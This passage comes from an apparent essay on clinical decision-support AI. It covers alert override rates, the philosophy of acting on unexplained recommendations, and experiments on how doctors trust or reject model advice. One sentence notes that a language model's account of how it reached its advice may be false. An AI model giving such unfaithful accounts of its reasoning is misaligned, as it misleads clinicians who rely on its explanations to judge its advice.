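share of alerts that are true = p × sensitivity / alerts per assessment

*Sensitivity* is the share of real problems that the model flags, and *specificity* is the share of other cases that it leaves unflagged. *MultiCardioNet* cites a model of deterioration in intensive care with a sensitivity of 85.3% and a specificity of 66.7%. If a ward ran a model this accurate every hour, a nurse looking after six patients for 12 hours would have 72 assessments per shift. The last row shows a hypothetical stricter threshold, with a sensitivity of 55% and a specificity of 95%.

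| Assessments that precede deterioration | Alerts per shift | True | False | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 26 | 3 | 23 | 88% |
| 1% | 24 | Less than 1 | 24 | 97% |
| 5%, stricter threshold | 5 | 2 | 3 | 63% |

In the first row, the nurse gets an alert about every 28 minutes, and nearly nine in ten are false. The stricter threshold loses about one true alert per shift and avoids about 19 false ones. Many of the false alerts would concern the same patient hour after hour, so hiding repeats would also reduce false alerts.

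The Taiwanese trial sent very few alerts. If half the patients were in the alert group and a tenth of those triggered one alert each, each doctor received about 20 in the whole trial. The kidney trial generated 226,316 alerts for 6,030 patients, or about 38 per patient, although this includes silent alerts that the software logged for the comparison group.

Measured override rates vary widely, partly because studies count different things.

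| Alert | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide risk, pop-up | Visits with no decision to assess the patient | 58% |
| Suicide risk, side panel | The same | 96% |
| AI Consult, 2025 study | Visits that ended with a red warning unresolved | 35–40% at first, later 20% |
| AI Consult, randomised trial | Red alerts that clinicians did not follow at all | 23% |

In breast screening, reviewers rejected about half of the flags in the German study and 96% in the Scottish one. Most of the Scottish flags were false, so a high rejection rate does not prove that clinicians are careless.

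### How a failing alert shows itself

The most obvious sign of a failing alert is that clinicians override it almost every time, but a hospital needs a comparison to interpret those overrides. Penda had one because its software also ran silently for clinicians without the tool. In the first weeks, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with an unresolved red warning, so showing the alerts made little difference. Penda then made the tool faster, coached its staff and told each clinician how they ranked against their colleagues. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians who saw the alerts and stayed at 40% among the others.

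Ranking clinicians by how often they clear a warning is risky because it also penalises correct refusals. It was probably acceptable at Penda, where experts in the later trial judged 92% of red alerts mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The same ranking would teach clinicians to obey a treatment model even when its accuracy is unknown and its recommendations are unexplained.

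Closing a 60-word alert within two seconds is another sign that the clinician has not read it, since reading it takes about 15 seconds. The clinician may have seen the same alert an hour earlier, however, so the hospital should time only the first alert for each patient.

An alert can also fail after a clinician accepts it, because the clinician may not follow through. After the suicide-risk pop-up, clinicians chose to assess the patient in 121 visits, but the notes contained an assessment for only 63 of them. Some clinicians may have asked the questions without writing anything down, and others may have clicked the button just to clear the screen. With the heart-tracing model, a doctor could similarly accept the alert and never order the ultrasound.

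Partial acceptance is harder to spot. In the randomised trial in Kenya, experts judged clinicians' responses to 716 of 1,000 red alerts to be unjustified, but clinicians had rejected the advice outright in only 232 cases. In at least 484 of the unjustified responses, the clinician had followed some or all of the advice, so an override rate would not have included them.

Hospital managers may judge an alert differently from the clinicians who receive it. In the qualitative study of hospital alerts, administrators called an alert successful if it worked as designed and helped the hospital comply with regulations or respond to safety events. Clinicians wanted the alerts to change treatment and improve patients' outcomes.

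## Deciding on one recommendation without an explanation

A clinician who receives an alert has to accept or refuse a recommendation about one patient, sometimes within minutes. If the recommendation matches what they already planned, they have their own reasons for it. If it departs from established practice, their only evidence for it may be the model's results in testing, and philosophers disagree about whether that is enough to justify accepting it.

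### Whether reliability is enough

Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieves pain, and researchers still cannot fully explain why lithium stabilises mood. In *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, Chan (2023) recounts how the philosopher Alex John London uses these drugs to argue that a model's opacity is not in itself a reason to reject it. A convincing explanation can also be wrong. For decades surgeons treated breast cancer by removing the whole breast and the chest muscle because they believed that taking more tissue would stop the cancer from returning. Trials later showed that smaller operations worked just as well.

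London also argues that insisting on explanations can lead to deaths. If a model whose outputs nobody can explain finds 90 of every 100 cancers, and a simpler model that doctors can follow finds 80, a hospital that insists on the simpler model misses ten more of every 100. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" unless patients gain something that makes up for the loss.

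In *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) argue that a model's accuracy helps patients only if doctors act on its recommendations. Suppose a simpler model correctly flags 80 cancers and a more accurate one flags 90. If doctors acted on 95% of the simpler model's correct flags but only 80% of the more accurate model's, they would find 76 cancers with the simpler model and 72 with the other. A trial would have to test whether doctors behave this way, and the results may well differ between hospitals.

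*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* reviews 34 papers on the dispute and defends London's side with a mathematical argument: explainable models are a subset of all models, so the best explainable model can never perform better than the best model overall. That is true, but a hospital chooses among the few products on sale, and the best of those could be explainable.

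Durán and Jongsma (2021) defend a more limited position in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* They hold that a doctor can be justified in believing a model's result without being justified in acting on it. Believing it requires evidence that the model is reliable, such as tests against known answers and real data, checks that the results do not depend on arbitrary features of the model, a record of past successes and failures, and the judgement of experts. Acting on it also requires someone to weigh what is at stake for the patient.

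One example is a model that predicts sepsis in premature babies. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, because the infection can be fatal. Others would wait for symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects and some of the babies would never have become ill. Both groups are putting safety first, and both can accept the prediction.

This division is harder to maintain when the model recommends a treatment. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, point out that such a recommendation may contain hidden judgements, for example about how much pain is worth bearing for a longer life. In the vasopressin model, one such judgement is at least on record, in the values the reward assigns to a death and to a lower norepinephrine dose. A doctor who does not accept those values may have no reason to start the drug, even if they believe the model is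 very good at maximising the reward.

### Whether doctors owe patients reasons

In *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, Bjerring and Busch assume that models will eventually outperform doctors. Doctors would then have a duty to follow them, other things being equal, much as a general practitioner defers to a specialist about a scan. But doctors are also supposed to share information with patients and make decisions with them, and a doctor who follows a model without knowing its reasons has less to share. Bjerring and Busch argue that these duties conflict but do not try to resolve the conflict.

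Chan goes further and argues that doctors should generally not rely on such models. Patients who understand how the doctor reached an upsetting diagnosis are less likely to deny it, and patients who know why they are taking a drug are more likely to put up with its side effects. Answering their questions also treats them with respect. Chan allows two exceptions. A doctor may use a model as a "co-pilot", like a spellchecker, if they can independently confirm its suggestions. They may also use it, with consent, for a patient whose outlook is so poor that there is little to lose.

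Septic shock is severe, but it doesn't fit the second exception. Roughly two-thirds of patients survive with usual care, so they have a lot to lose.

One objection to Chan is that doctors often cannot explain diseases either. The same review compares an unexplained output with an *idiopathic* diagnosis, meaning a diagnosis of a disease with no known cause, and finds no debate about whether such diagnoses undermine consent. The comparison is only partly fair, because a doctor who makes such a diagnosis can usually say which causes the tests ruled out.

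Patients need a reason for the treatment, and the doctor can often give one without knowing how the model works. If the model flags a heart tracing and a follow-up ultrasound shows a weak heart, the doctor can give the ultrasound result as the reason. The editorial *Data-intensive medicine and healthcare* summarises an argument by Pierce and colleagues that accuracy is enough for the current patient. They think the best reason to want a scientific explanation is that it could improve the care of future patients.

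### Where the comparison with drugs fails

A drug trial tests a defined treatment in a defined group of patients, but a model's accuracy is an average over many different recommendations, most of which may match what doctors already do. Suppose a model makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 950 match established practice and 50 depart from it. If 940 of the 950 and 20 of the 50 are right, the model is right 96% of the time overall but only 40% of the time when it departs from established practice. A doctor who relied on the 96% figure would follow all 50 departures, and 30 of them would be wrong.

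Chan makes a different objection to the comparison. A doctor who prescribes lithium knows which facts led to the choice, such as the patient's unstable mood and the success rate in trials with similar people. A doctor given an unexplained recommendation does not know which facts about the patient led to it. If a trial supports the recommended treatment for the patient's condition, the doctor can look it up and rely on it, and the model then only assists the doctor's decision. There is usually no such trial when the model recommends a treatment outside guidelines.

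Drug trial results also tend to transfer between hospitals better than results for models do. The review cites a model for diabetic eye disease that beat specialists during development but could not grade many of the images from a hospital in Thailand because the lighting was poor. The review argues that doctors can compare their patient with the people in the training data, as they would with the people in a drug trial. That works for differences in age or ethnicity, but it would not have revealed the lighting problem in Thailand.

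Models also change, as Véliz and colleagues note, whereas aspirin works the same way every year. Even a model that stays the same can go out of date. In their example, a model learns to associate living near a toxic factory with severe cancer, and it keeps overdiagnosing people who live there after the factory has closed.

The argument from reliability therefore justifies following a departure only if somebody has tested departures of that kind, in similar patients, with the current version of the model. Demanding an explanation as well seems excessive when that evidence exists. Most departures have not been tested this way, so the doctor has to treat the recommendation as an opinion of uncertain value.

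### A colleague who cannot answer questions

Philosophers have studied what people should believe when someone equally competent disagrees with them, and some apply this work to disagreements with models. *The Deception of Certainty* quotes Grote and Berens, who define *peer disagreement* as disagreement between two equally competent parties about a claim in their field, and then ask how much weight a doctor should give to an algorithm's diagnosis.

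In *Black-box AI in Medicine*, Mishra compares several answers. On the *equal weight* view, a doctor who puts the chance of a disease at 30% and disagrees with a peer who puts it at 70% should move to 50%. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* describes much the same method for a whole list of possible diagnoses. On the *steadfast* view, the doctor may reasonably stay at 30%. If each side only answers yes or no, splitting the difference leaves the doctor undecided while the patient waits.

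Mishra also considers treating the model's output like a laboratory result and updating with Bayes' rule. This is the same formula that gives the share of alerts that are true, except that p is now the doctor's own estimate before seeing the model's output. Suppose a doctor examines a scan and puts the chance of cancer at 10%. A model with 87% sensitivity and 92.5% specificity then flags the scan, which raises the chance to 56%. That sensitivity and specificity are the averages for the best imaging models in an analysis Mishra cites.

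This is too simple, as Mishra points out, because the formula leaves out how good the doctor is. An expert and a beginner who start at 10% both end at 56%. The sensitivity is also misleading, since it includes cancers that any doctor would have seen. It may be much lower among cancers that look harmless to this doctor. If it is 40%, the chance of cancer rises only to 37%.

Overall accuracy also does not show how far a doctor should defer to a model. In an invented example that illustrates Mishra's argument, a doctor is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, each with two possible answers, and can consult one of two models.

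| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right overall | 930 | 950 |
| Disagreements with the doctor | 30 | 90 |
| Model right when they disagree | 30 (100%) | 70 (78%) |

Model A is right whenever the doctor is, and in 30 other cases. Model B is more accurate overall, but it is wrong in 20 cases that the doctor gets right. On this record, the doctor should always defer to Model A but be more cautious with Model B. Mishra therefore wants developers to report who was right when the model and doctors disagreed. Developers could do this for many diagnoses, but not for the vasopressin model's recommendations.

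A doctor can judge a human colleague's recommendation by more than the colleague's track record, for example by asking whether the colleague noticed the patient's allergy. The colleague may have overlooked it, or may know of a trial that makes it irrelevant, and either answer could settle whether to follow the recommendation. A doctor cannot question a model that outputs only "start" or "do not start". Language models do answer questions, and their arguments are worth checking, but their account of how they reached the advice may be false. Heat maps help even less. Hatherley and colleagues observe that highlighting the features of a breast scan that led to a "high risk" result gives a doctor little reason to accept that result, particularly if the doctor disagrees.

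Kempt and Nagel, who also write about models as second opinions, propose that a second human doctor give an opinion when the model disagrees with the doctor in charge. The second doctor can answer questions. However, two doctors with similar training may both reject a recommendation simply because it is unusual, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The second doctor is probably more useful for spotting facts that the first one missed.

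### Checks that need no explanation

A clinician can examine a recommendation from the outside, without knowing how the model produced it.

| Question | How to check | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Are the inputs correct? | Compare the values the model used with the patient and the latest results | The model may misuse correct values |
| Does the patient resemble those tested? | Compare age, illness, treatment and equipment with the published tests | Some differences are not on record |
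| Does the advice survive small changes? | Rerun the model with slightly different inputs | Stable advice can be wrong |
| Is the action within safe limits? | Look up maximum doses, interactions and reasons to avoid the treatment | A safe treatment may be useless |
| Can the clinician try it and reverse it? | Decide beforehand what to watch and when to stop | The patient may have improved anyway |
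| Can a test settle it? | Order the test if its risks are acceptable | Tests also make errors |
| Does a second clinician agree? | Ask for their opinion before showing them the model's | Both may be following habit |

Only the confirmatory test shows fairly directly whether the recommendation was right. The other checks catch particular faults or limit the damage from a mistake, so a wrong recommendation can pass all of them.

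Checking the inputs is usually quickest, and it can reveal large errors. If someone enters an 80-kilogram patient's weight in pounds, the software records it as 176 kilograms. A norepinephrine dose of 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute then appears as 0.09, and the model's recommendation is based on data that make the patient seem much less ill than he is.

Small changes are harder to test by hand, so the software should do it:

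1. It takes the usual measurement error for each input, for example 0.2 either way for a lactate level of 2.6.
2. It reruns the model perhaps 20 times with values drawn at random from within these ranges.
3. It shows the clinician how often the advice stayed the same.

If the advice changes in eight of the 20 runs, the patient is close to the point at which the model switches from one option to the other. The advice may still be right, since every yes-or-no rule has such a point. But if the model works well, the two options should be about equally good there, and the clinician loses little by choosing the usual one. Stable advice is only limited evidence that the advice is right, because a model that recommends vasopressin for 87% of patients will give the same answer after most small changes even when that answer is wrong.

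Clinicians should ask whether they can reverse the effects of usual care as well as those of the recommended action. A doctor can still start an infusion after waiting an hour, but one who dismisses a cancer flag for a year may miss the chance to treat a cancer early.

If an input is wrong or the recommendation breaches a safety limit, the clinician should not follow it until someone corrects the fault. If a safe test can settle the question in time, the clinician should order it instead of deciding whether to trust the model. If there is no such test, the clinician needs either trial evidence for this kind of departure from usual care or a reason of their own, such as a finding they noticed only because the alert made them look again. Without one of these, the clinician should continue usual care. This rule will reject some correct recommendations, especially those that rest on patterns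 nobody can see, and some patients will die as a result, which is the objection London would raise.

### One case, from alert to record

In this invented case, a hospital is taking part in a randomised trial of the vasopressin model, so its doctors see the recommendations and may refuse them. A 64-year-old man with pneumonia has been in septic shock for four hours and is receiving norepinephrine at 0.20. The model recommends starting vasopressin now, but his doctor would wait.

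The doctor first checks the model's inputs against the patient. The norepinephrine dose is correct, but the lactate level of 3.9 is two hours old. A new sample gives 2.6, and the model still recommends starting.

The patient's age and illness are typical of the people in the OVISS study, but the study's data did not include antibiotics, and he received his first dose three hours ago. His norepinephrine dose has also fallen from 0.28 to 0.20 in the past two hours, a sign of recovery that the model may miss.

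The advice stays the same in all 20 reruns, which means little for the reason already given. The man has no condition that would make vasopressin unusually risky, and a quick ultrasound shows that his heart is pumping well. The treatment is also partly reversible. Its effect on blood pressure fades within about 20 minutes of stopping the drug, but vasopressin can reduce the blood supply to the fingers or gut, and that damage may last. A rise in blood pressure would not show that the advice was right, because vasopressin raises blood pressure whether or not it improves survival.

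No test can settle the timing, so the doctor asks a colleague who doesn't know what the model recommended to examine the patient. After the examination, the colleague says they would also choose to wait.

The doctor decides to wait. The patient is improving, the VASSPR trial found no benefit from starting early, and the doctor can start the drug within minutes if the patient gets worse. If his norepinephrine dose had risen from 0.05 to 0.20 in the same two hours, starting would have been defensible. Some doctors already start at that dose, and the rapid rise would have given this doctor a reason of their own to start.

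| Entry | What the doctor writes |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | 14.05, model version 2.3: start vasopressin |
| Inputs | Norepinephrine 0.20, correct. Lactate out of date; new value 2.6, advice unchanged |
| Checks | No particular reason to avoid the drug. Heart ultrasound normal. Advice stable in 20 of 20 reruns. No test available for timing |
| Second opinion | Dr Shah, before seeing the model's advice: wait |
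| Decision | Wait |
| Reason | Norepinephrine down from 0.28 to 0.20 in two hours, antibiotics given at 11.05. The model may not take account of either |
| Next step | Review at 15.05. Start if norepinephrine reaches 0.30 or blood pressure falls despite a higher dose |
| Family | Explained the decision and the model's advice to his daughter |

The most important entry is the reason. The next doctor would learn nothing useful from "Disagreed with AI", but could check an hour later whether the dose is still falling. If it has started to rise, the reason for waiting no longer applies. A full record also matters if the case reaches court, because English courts may draw conclusions against a party that failed to preserve information under its control (Berz, 2026, *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*).

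### What to tell the patient

To give informed consent, a patient needs to know a treatment's risks, benefits and alternatives. Several papers in the review argue that informed consent has never required knowing how the treatment works. On that view, a patient can consent to a scan that a model recommended just as they can consent to lithium. Gerdes, in *Human-centered AI in Healthcare*, likewise argues that rigorous validation can partly provide the explanation patients need to decide for themselves.

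Véliz and colleagues are less confident, because neither patient nor doctor can see which values led to the recommendation. If a model ranks chemotherapy regimens by expected survival, a patient who cares more about avoiding pain may agree to one they would not otherwise have chosen. Durán and Jongsma answer that the problem is too little choice, and they want the software to list several suitable treatments with their risks and side effects. A list helps, but its order still reflects somebody's values. Developers could partly address this by stating what they built the model to maximise. The doctor could then tell the patient, even if nobody can explain the individual recommendation.

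Berz argues that English law entitles patients to know when a model plays a meaningful part in their diagnosis or treatment. This applies especially when the model largely replaces the doctor's judgement, makes up for a lack of expertise or introduces new risks because nobody can explain it. Since the *Montgomery* case of 2015, doctors have also had to disclose risks that a reasonable person in the patient's position would consider significant. They may need to tell a patient if the model is known to do worse in a group the patient belongs to. Berz thinks the duty may not apply when nobody has tested the model in that group and no weakness is known. That seems too lenient for a departure, where the lack of testing may be the most important thing a patient could learn.

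The conversation can be short. After a flagged heart tracing, a doctor might say: "A computer program found a pattern in your tracing that it links to a weak heart. I can't see the pattern myself. Of the people with this result who had a scan, between one in five and one in three had a weak heart. The scan is safe, and it will show whether you do." This tells the patient what the model contributed, how often this result is right and what happens next, without unnecessary details of the model's architecture.

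When the doctor rejects the recommendation, it is less clear what to tell the patient. If the recommendation was based on a wrong body weight, the doctor has little reason to mention it. If the doctor cannot rule out that the recommendation is right, and a reasonable patient might choose differently, the patient should probably hear about it. Chan considers it reasonable to tell the patient that the model recommended something else, explain that nobody can see why, and let the patient decide.

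*German medical students´ views regarding artificial intelligence in medicine* reports a survey of 833 students about cases in which a doctor and a well-tested, accurate algorithm disagree about treatment. Of these students, 82.5% agreed that the doctor's judgement should prevail, and 8.4% favoured the algorithm. Only 30.5% thought the patient should choose between them.

The students' reluctance is understandable, since a patient is even less able than the doctor to judge which of the two is right. But a patient with a suspicious spot on a scan doesn't need to judge that to decide whether they would rather have a biopsy now or another scan in three months, provided that the doctor explains the possible harms of each choice.

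## How clinicians come to trust or reject unexplained advice

A doctor who works through a list of checks has grounds for following or refusing a recommendation. In experiments, though, doctors seem to judge advice mostly by how far it differs from their own initial judgment. This catches gross errors well. It probably also leads them to refuse correct advice that departs from usual practice, although hardly any experiments have tested that directly.

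### More trust or better-placed trust

Hospitals and developers often want clinicians to trust a model more. Whether that helps patients depends on which recommendations clinicians trust more. In the earlier example, a doctor and a model disagreed in 100 cases, and the model was right in 60 of them. The table shows three ways the doctor might respond.

| Doctor | Follows the model when it is right (60 cases) | Follows the model when it is wrong (40 cases) | Right decisions |
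|---|---|---|---|
| Follows half the advice at random | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Trusts the model more | 48 | 32 | 56 |
| Places trust better | 42 | 8 | 74 |

The doctor in the last row follows no more advice than the one in the first, but makes 24 more right decisions. If the model were right in only 40 of the 100 cases, trusting it more would lower the number of right decisions from 50 to 44.

A hospital that only counts accepted recommendations cannot tell whether clinicians are accepting good advice or bad. Asking clinicians how much they trust the model doesn't show this either, because they may feel equally sure about both. To measure whether trust has become better placed, researchers must know which advice was right and report separately how often clinicians followed right and wrong advice.

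### The Imperial College simulation

The reviewer's error rates in the formula for the review threshold came from an experiment at Imperial College London. Festor and colleagues put 38 intensive care doctors, one at a time, in a mock ward with a mannequin, a monitor, a paper chart and a researcher who played the nurse. Each doctor saw six patients with sepsis, which gave 228 trials. For each patient, the doctor prescribed fluid and norepinephrine for the next hour, saw a recommendation on a screen, and prescribed again. They then said whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out.

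Four of the six recommendations were safe and two were unsafe. The first was always safe, so the doctors would begin with some trust. The researchers told the doctors that the system had done well on past records but that nobody had tested it prospectively. There was no system, and the researchers had made up all the advice.

The doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The study's abstract gives 92% for the unsafe ones, but that figure includes doctors who asked for a senior opinion instead of stopping the advice themselves. A senior colleague would probably have stopped it, though the experiment did not test this. Junior doctors asked for a second opinion in 70% of cases and senior doctors in 28%.

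Special glasses recorded where the doctors looked. After an unsafe recommendation, they looked at the AI screen about 37% more often than after a safe one. They did not look more at the explanations on that screen, nor did they go back to the patient's chart or monitor to find out what was wrong. Apparently they could tell from the recommendation itself. (The glasses produced usable data for only 19 doctors, six of them senior, so this result may describe junior doctors better.)

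Doctors could tell the recommendations were unsafe because the errors were extreme. One, for example, was to sharply raise the vasopressor dose in a patient with leaky heart valves whose blood pressure was already high, which a doctor can refuse without investigating. The 83% figure is therefore probably too high for ordinary practice, where doctors would also have less time.

The 29% is harder to interpret. Nobody knows the best dose for these patients, and the doctors' own first prescriptions for the same patient varied widely, so a "safe" dose was not necessarily the right one. Some doctors may have stopped a safe dose because they preferred another. More importantly, the experiment had no category for advice that was unusual but right, so it cannot show how often doctors would reject such advice. That error matters most for a model meant to improve on usual care. Festor and colleagues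 call this the "mysterious oracle dilemma", in which a system may give better results on average but its users cannot tell which of its surprising recommendations are bad.

Advice can also influence doctors who refuse it. The researchers measured how far each doctor moved from their first dose towards the recommended one, as a share of the distance between the two. This share did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice. The doctors who moved furthest towards unsafe advice tended to ask for a second opinion, which may reduce the risk if a second doctor is available.

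In one of the two unsafe cases, the nurse made three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind. Nearly all the doctors kept to their decision, but two junior doctors who had meant to stop the unsafe recommendation let it go ahead.

### Earlier work on treatment advice

Two experiments from 2023 used advice from a real model, the AI Clinician, which recommends doses of fluid and vasopressors. Like the vasopressin model, it was trained by reinforcement learning on past intensive care records. In the first experiment, *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023), 86 intensive care doctors each prescribed for 16 patients on a computer. For each patient, they saw either no advice, what other doctors had prescribed, the model's doses, or the model's doses with a list of the inputs that had influenced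 them most. The table shows the average change in dose compared with doctors who saw no advice.

| What the doctor saw | Fluid (ml per hour) | Vasopressor (micrograms per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| The model's doses | 90 | 0.05 |
| The model's doses with an explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

Only the changes in the last two rows were statistically significant. The model and the colleagues recommended different doses, so the results don't show that doctors trust a machine more than their colleagues. Comparing the last two rows is fairer, and the explanation made almost no difference there.

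The doctors rated the explanations at about 2 out of 5 for usefulness. Neither these ratings nor the doctors' general attitude to AI predicted whether they followed the advice. Several commented that the listed inputs made no physiological sense to them. This is a problem with using any model that finds patterns clinicians don't know about, because an accurate explanation of such a pattern will look implausible to them.

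The second experiment more directly addresses advice that departs from clinicians' practice. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) chose four patients for whom the AI Clinician's advice differed substantially from the treatment clinicians had given. They asked 24 intensive care clinicians to think aloud while deciding whether to start, increase, reduce or stop each treatment. Each clinician considered one patient without the model and three with it, with a different display each time.

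Clinicians who saw the model's advice made the same choice as the model in about 42% of decisions, compared with 33% for those who did not see it. Explanations raised clinicians' ratings of the model's usefulness and of its effect on their confidence, but did not make them agree with it more often. The explanations also made the cases feel harder. One clinician had assumed that the advice was based on a pressure reading, learned from the explanation's chart that it was based on a kidney test, and then spent effort trying to work out why.

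The recordings show the behavior behind the 42%. Seven clinicians ignored the model throughout, usually because they were already sure. Three accepted or rejected each recommendation as a whole, and two accepted at least part of every recommendation. The other twelve did what the researchers call *negotiation*, accepting some parts of a recommendation and changing or postponing others. One, for example, agreed with starting a vasopressor but wanted to give fluid first and see whether the patient responded within a couple of hours.

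Negotiation produces treatments that neither the model nor the clinician would have chosen alone, though it may often be good judgement. Clinicians matched the majority choice of the senior doctors in 63% of decisions without the model and 50% with it. Of the 36 decisions with the model that differed from the majority choice, only six fully matched the model's advice. The study is small, and these differences could be due to chance. If they are real, a hospital that has tested a model's recommendations still knows little about the treatment its patients will get, because nobody has tested the compromises.

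A later study of radiotherapy also found mixed responses to advice. In *Intricacies of human–AI interaction in dynamic decision-making for precision oncology*, Niraula, Cuneo and colleagues (2025) asked cancer doctors to adjust radiation doses halfway through treatment, first alone and then with a reinforcement learning tool. The doctors changed 57% of their decisions for lung cancer and 47% for liver cancer, mostly towards the tool's advice. Within one group, individual doctors ranged from changing none of their decisions to changing all of them. For liver cancer, doctors felt more confident the closer their dose was to standard care, both before and after seeing the tool's advice. For lung cancer, the link was weaker and could be due to chance.

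The same doctors reported more trust in the recommendations they followed more closely. Trust may have led them to follow the advice, or they may have trusted the advice because it agreed with them. The study cannot show which, because the doctors rated their trust at the same stage as they made their second decision.

### What explanations do to diagnosis

Diagnosis allows a better test, because researchers can know the right answer. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, a preprint by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), describes the largest recent experiment, which concerned skin disease. *Nature Medicine* published the study on 4 August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. In one part, 623 lay people each judged whether the moles in 12 photographs were melanomas. The AI was right about ten of the 12. Each person saw its prediction in one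 of four forms, and the table shows how the advice changed their accuracy, in percentage points.

| What people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation from a language model | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Each format that helped more when the AI was right also did more harm when it was wrong. The explanations increased trust in the AI but didn't help participants judge when to trust it. Compared with the bare prediction, the written explanation gained 4.8 points when the AI was right and lost 6.5 when it was wrong, so it helped overall only if the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. The AI in this experiment was well above that threshold, but a model may fall below it in the cases where its advice departs from usual clinical practice.

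In the other part, 153 primary care physicians had the much harder task of naming the disease in photographs of various skin conditions. Their first answer was right 11.5% of the time without help and about 33% of the time with the AI. Wrong advice had almost no effect on their accuracy, whichever explanation came with it. Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians' expertise protected them.

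That may be partly true, but doctors who get about one case in nine right have very little accuracy to lose. A physician who replaced one wrong diagnosis with the AI's different wrong diagnosis would not lower the score. The researchers also gave the task to 320 medical students, who relied on the AI more than the physicians did, so experience does seem to matter. It is unclear how well experience protects doctors on cases they would normally get right.

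The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a 2023 trial in which 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants judged why patients had respiratory failure. Without AI, they were right about 73% of the time. A reasonably accurate model improved this by 2.9 percentage points without an explanation and by 4.4 with a heat map. Deliberately biased models, such as one that predicted pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over, lowered accuracy by 11.3 points.

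The heat maps did not correct this. For the model biased by age, they highlighted low bone density instead of the lungs. A clinician who understood the heat map could have seen that the model was relying on the wrong part of the image, but some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia. An explanation that reveals a fault can therefore still fail as a safeguard if the reader has to know both what the colours mean and what they should have highlighted.

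Written reasoning did better in a 2026 experiment with 101 American radiologists, reported in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave each radiologist 20 published cases. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's answer as a plain diagnosis, as a list of five possible diagnoses with short reasons, or as one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step version were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI, and 7.2 points more often than those who saw the plain answer. The next table shows how often each group's diagnosis matched the model's first choice, with ranges that cover cases with correct and incorrect explanations.

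| What radiologists saw | Matched a right diagnosis | Matched a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Plain diagnosis | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 91–94% | 30% |

Spitzer and colleagues argue that visible reasoning helped the radiologists to notice errors. Radiologists who saw the model's reasoning accepted clearly fewer errors than those who saw a list of five diagnoses. But they accepted roughly three in ten wrong answers, about the same as those who saw only a plain diagnosis. Their advantage over the plain-diagnosis group came from accepting more right answers, and partly from the model itself, which was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it did not. The step-by-step version still did better after a statistical adjustment for this difference. The advantage disappeared when the researchers kept only the cases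 in which all versions of the model were equally right or wrong, though this also removed cases in which the advice could have made the most difference.

The radiologists also showed little sign of checking the steps. They accepted a correct diagnosis 94% of the time when its reasoning contained an error and 91% of the time when it did not. Some had presumably reached the diagnosis on their own and did not need the reasoning. The model alone scored higher than any of the groups.

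Other skin cancer studies link explanations to greater confidence but differ on whether explanations improve accuracy. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* reports that AI that marked an area and described it in words increased dermatologists' trust and confidence more than ordinary AI did. *From algorithm performance to clinical value in AI-assisted skin cancer diagnostics*, a review, cites a reader study in which explanations raised confidence but not accuracy. However, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, found a gain in accuracy.

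Explanations in terms that specialists already use may well help, because a dermatologist told that a lesion has an irregular border can look at the marked spot and check. But few researchers have tested whether such explanations help. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* cites a systematic review in which only three of 37 studies applying explainable AI to skin cancer images measured its effect on people's performance or confidence.

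For primary care physicians in the Nature Medicine study, the bare prediction helped most and the written explanation least. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports this as a finding, but in the preprint the gap of about eight points was not statistically significant. With the written explanations, however, the physicians' confidence tracked their accuracy moderately well (a correlation of 0.49), whereas without AI it hardly did (0.08). This may be more useful in a clinic than it was in the experiment, because a doctor who knows when they are unsure can ask for help.

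### Who should judge first

Xu and colleagues also varied when participants saw the AI's advice. Half gave their own diagnosis, then saw the advice and answered again. The others saw the advice first, answered, and then reconsidered with the advice hidden. Final accuracy was the same in both orders, for both lay people and physicians.

The researchers called participants *deferential* if they were never right when the AI was wrong. More participants were deferential when the advice came first. The share rose by 19 percentage points among physicians who saw written explanations and by about eight points on average among lay people, though the increase among lay people could be due to chance. Columbia DBMI quotes the lead author, Orson Xu, as saying that physicians deferred particularly strongly when the advice came first and included a written explanation.

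This measure is rather crude. Each person saw only two or three cases in which the AI was wrong, and a physician who ignored the AI but failed to diagnose those cases would also count as deferential. That may partly explain why deferential participants did worse before they saw any advice. A better measure would count how often people gave up their own correct answers.

However, Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions from diagnostic software improved accuracy if doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis, but hardly helped afterwards. A doctor who has committed to a diagnosis may defend it. In Sivaraman's experiment, several clinicians criticised the advice without questioning their own assessment.

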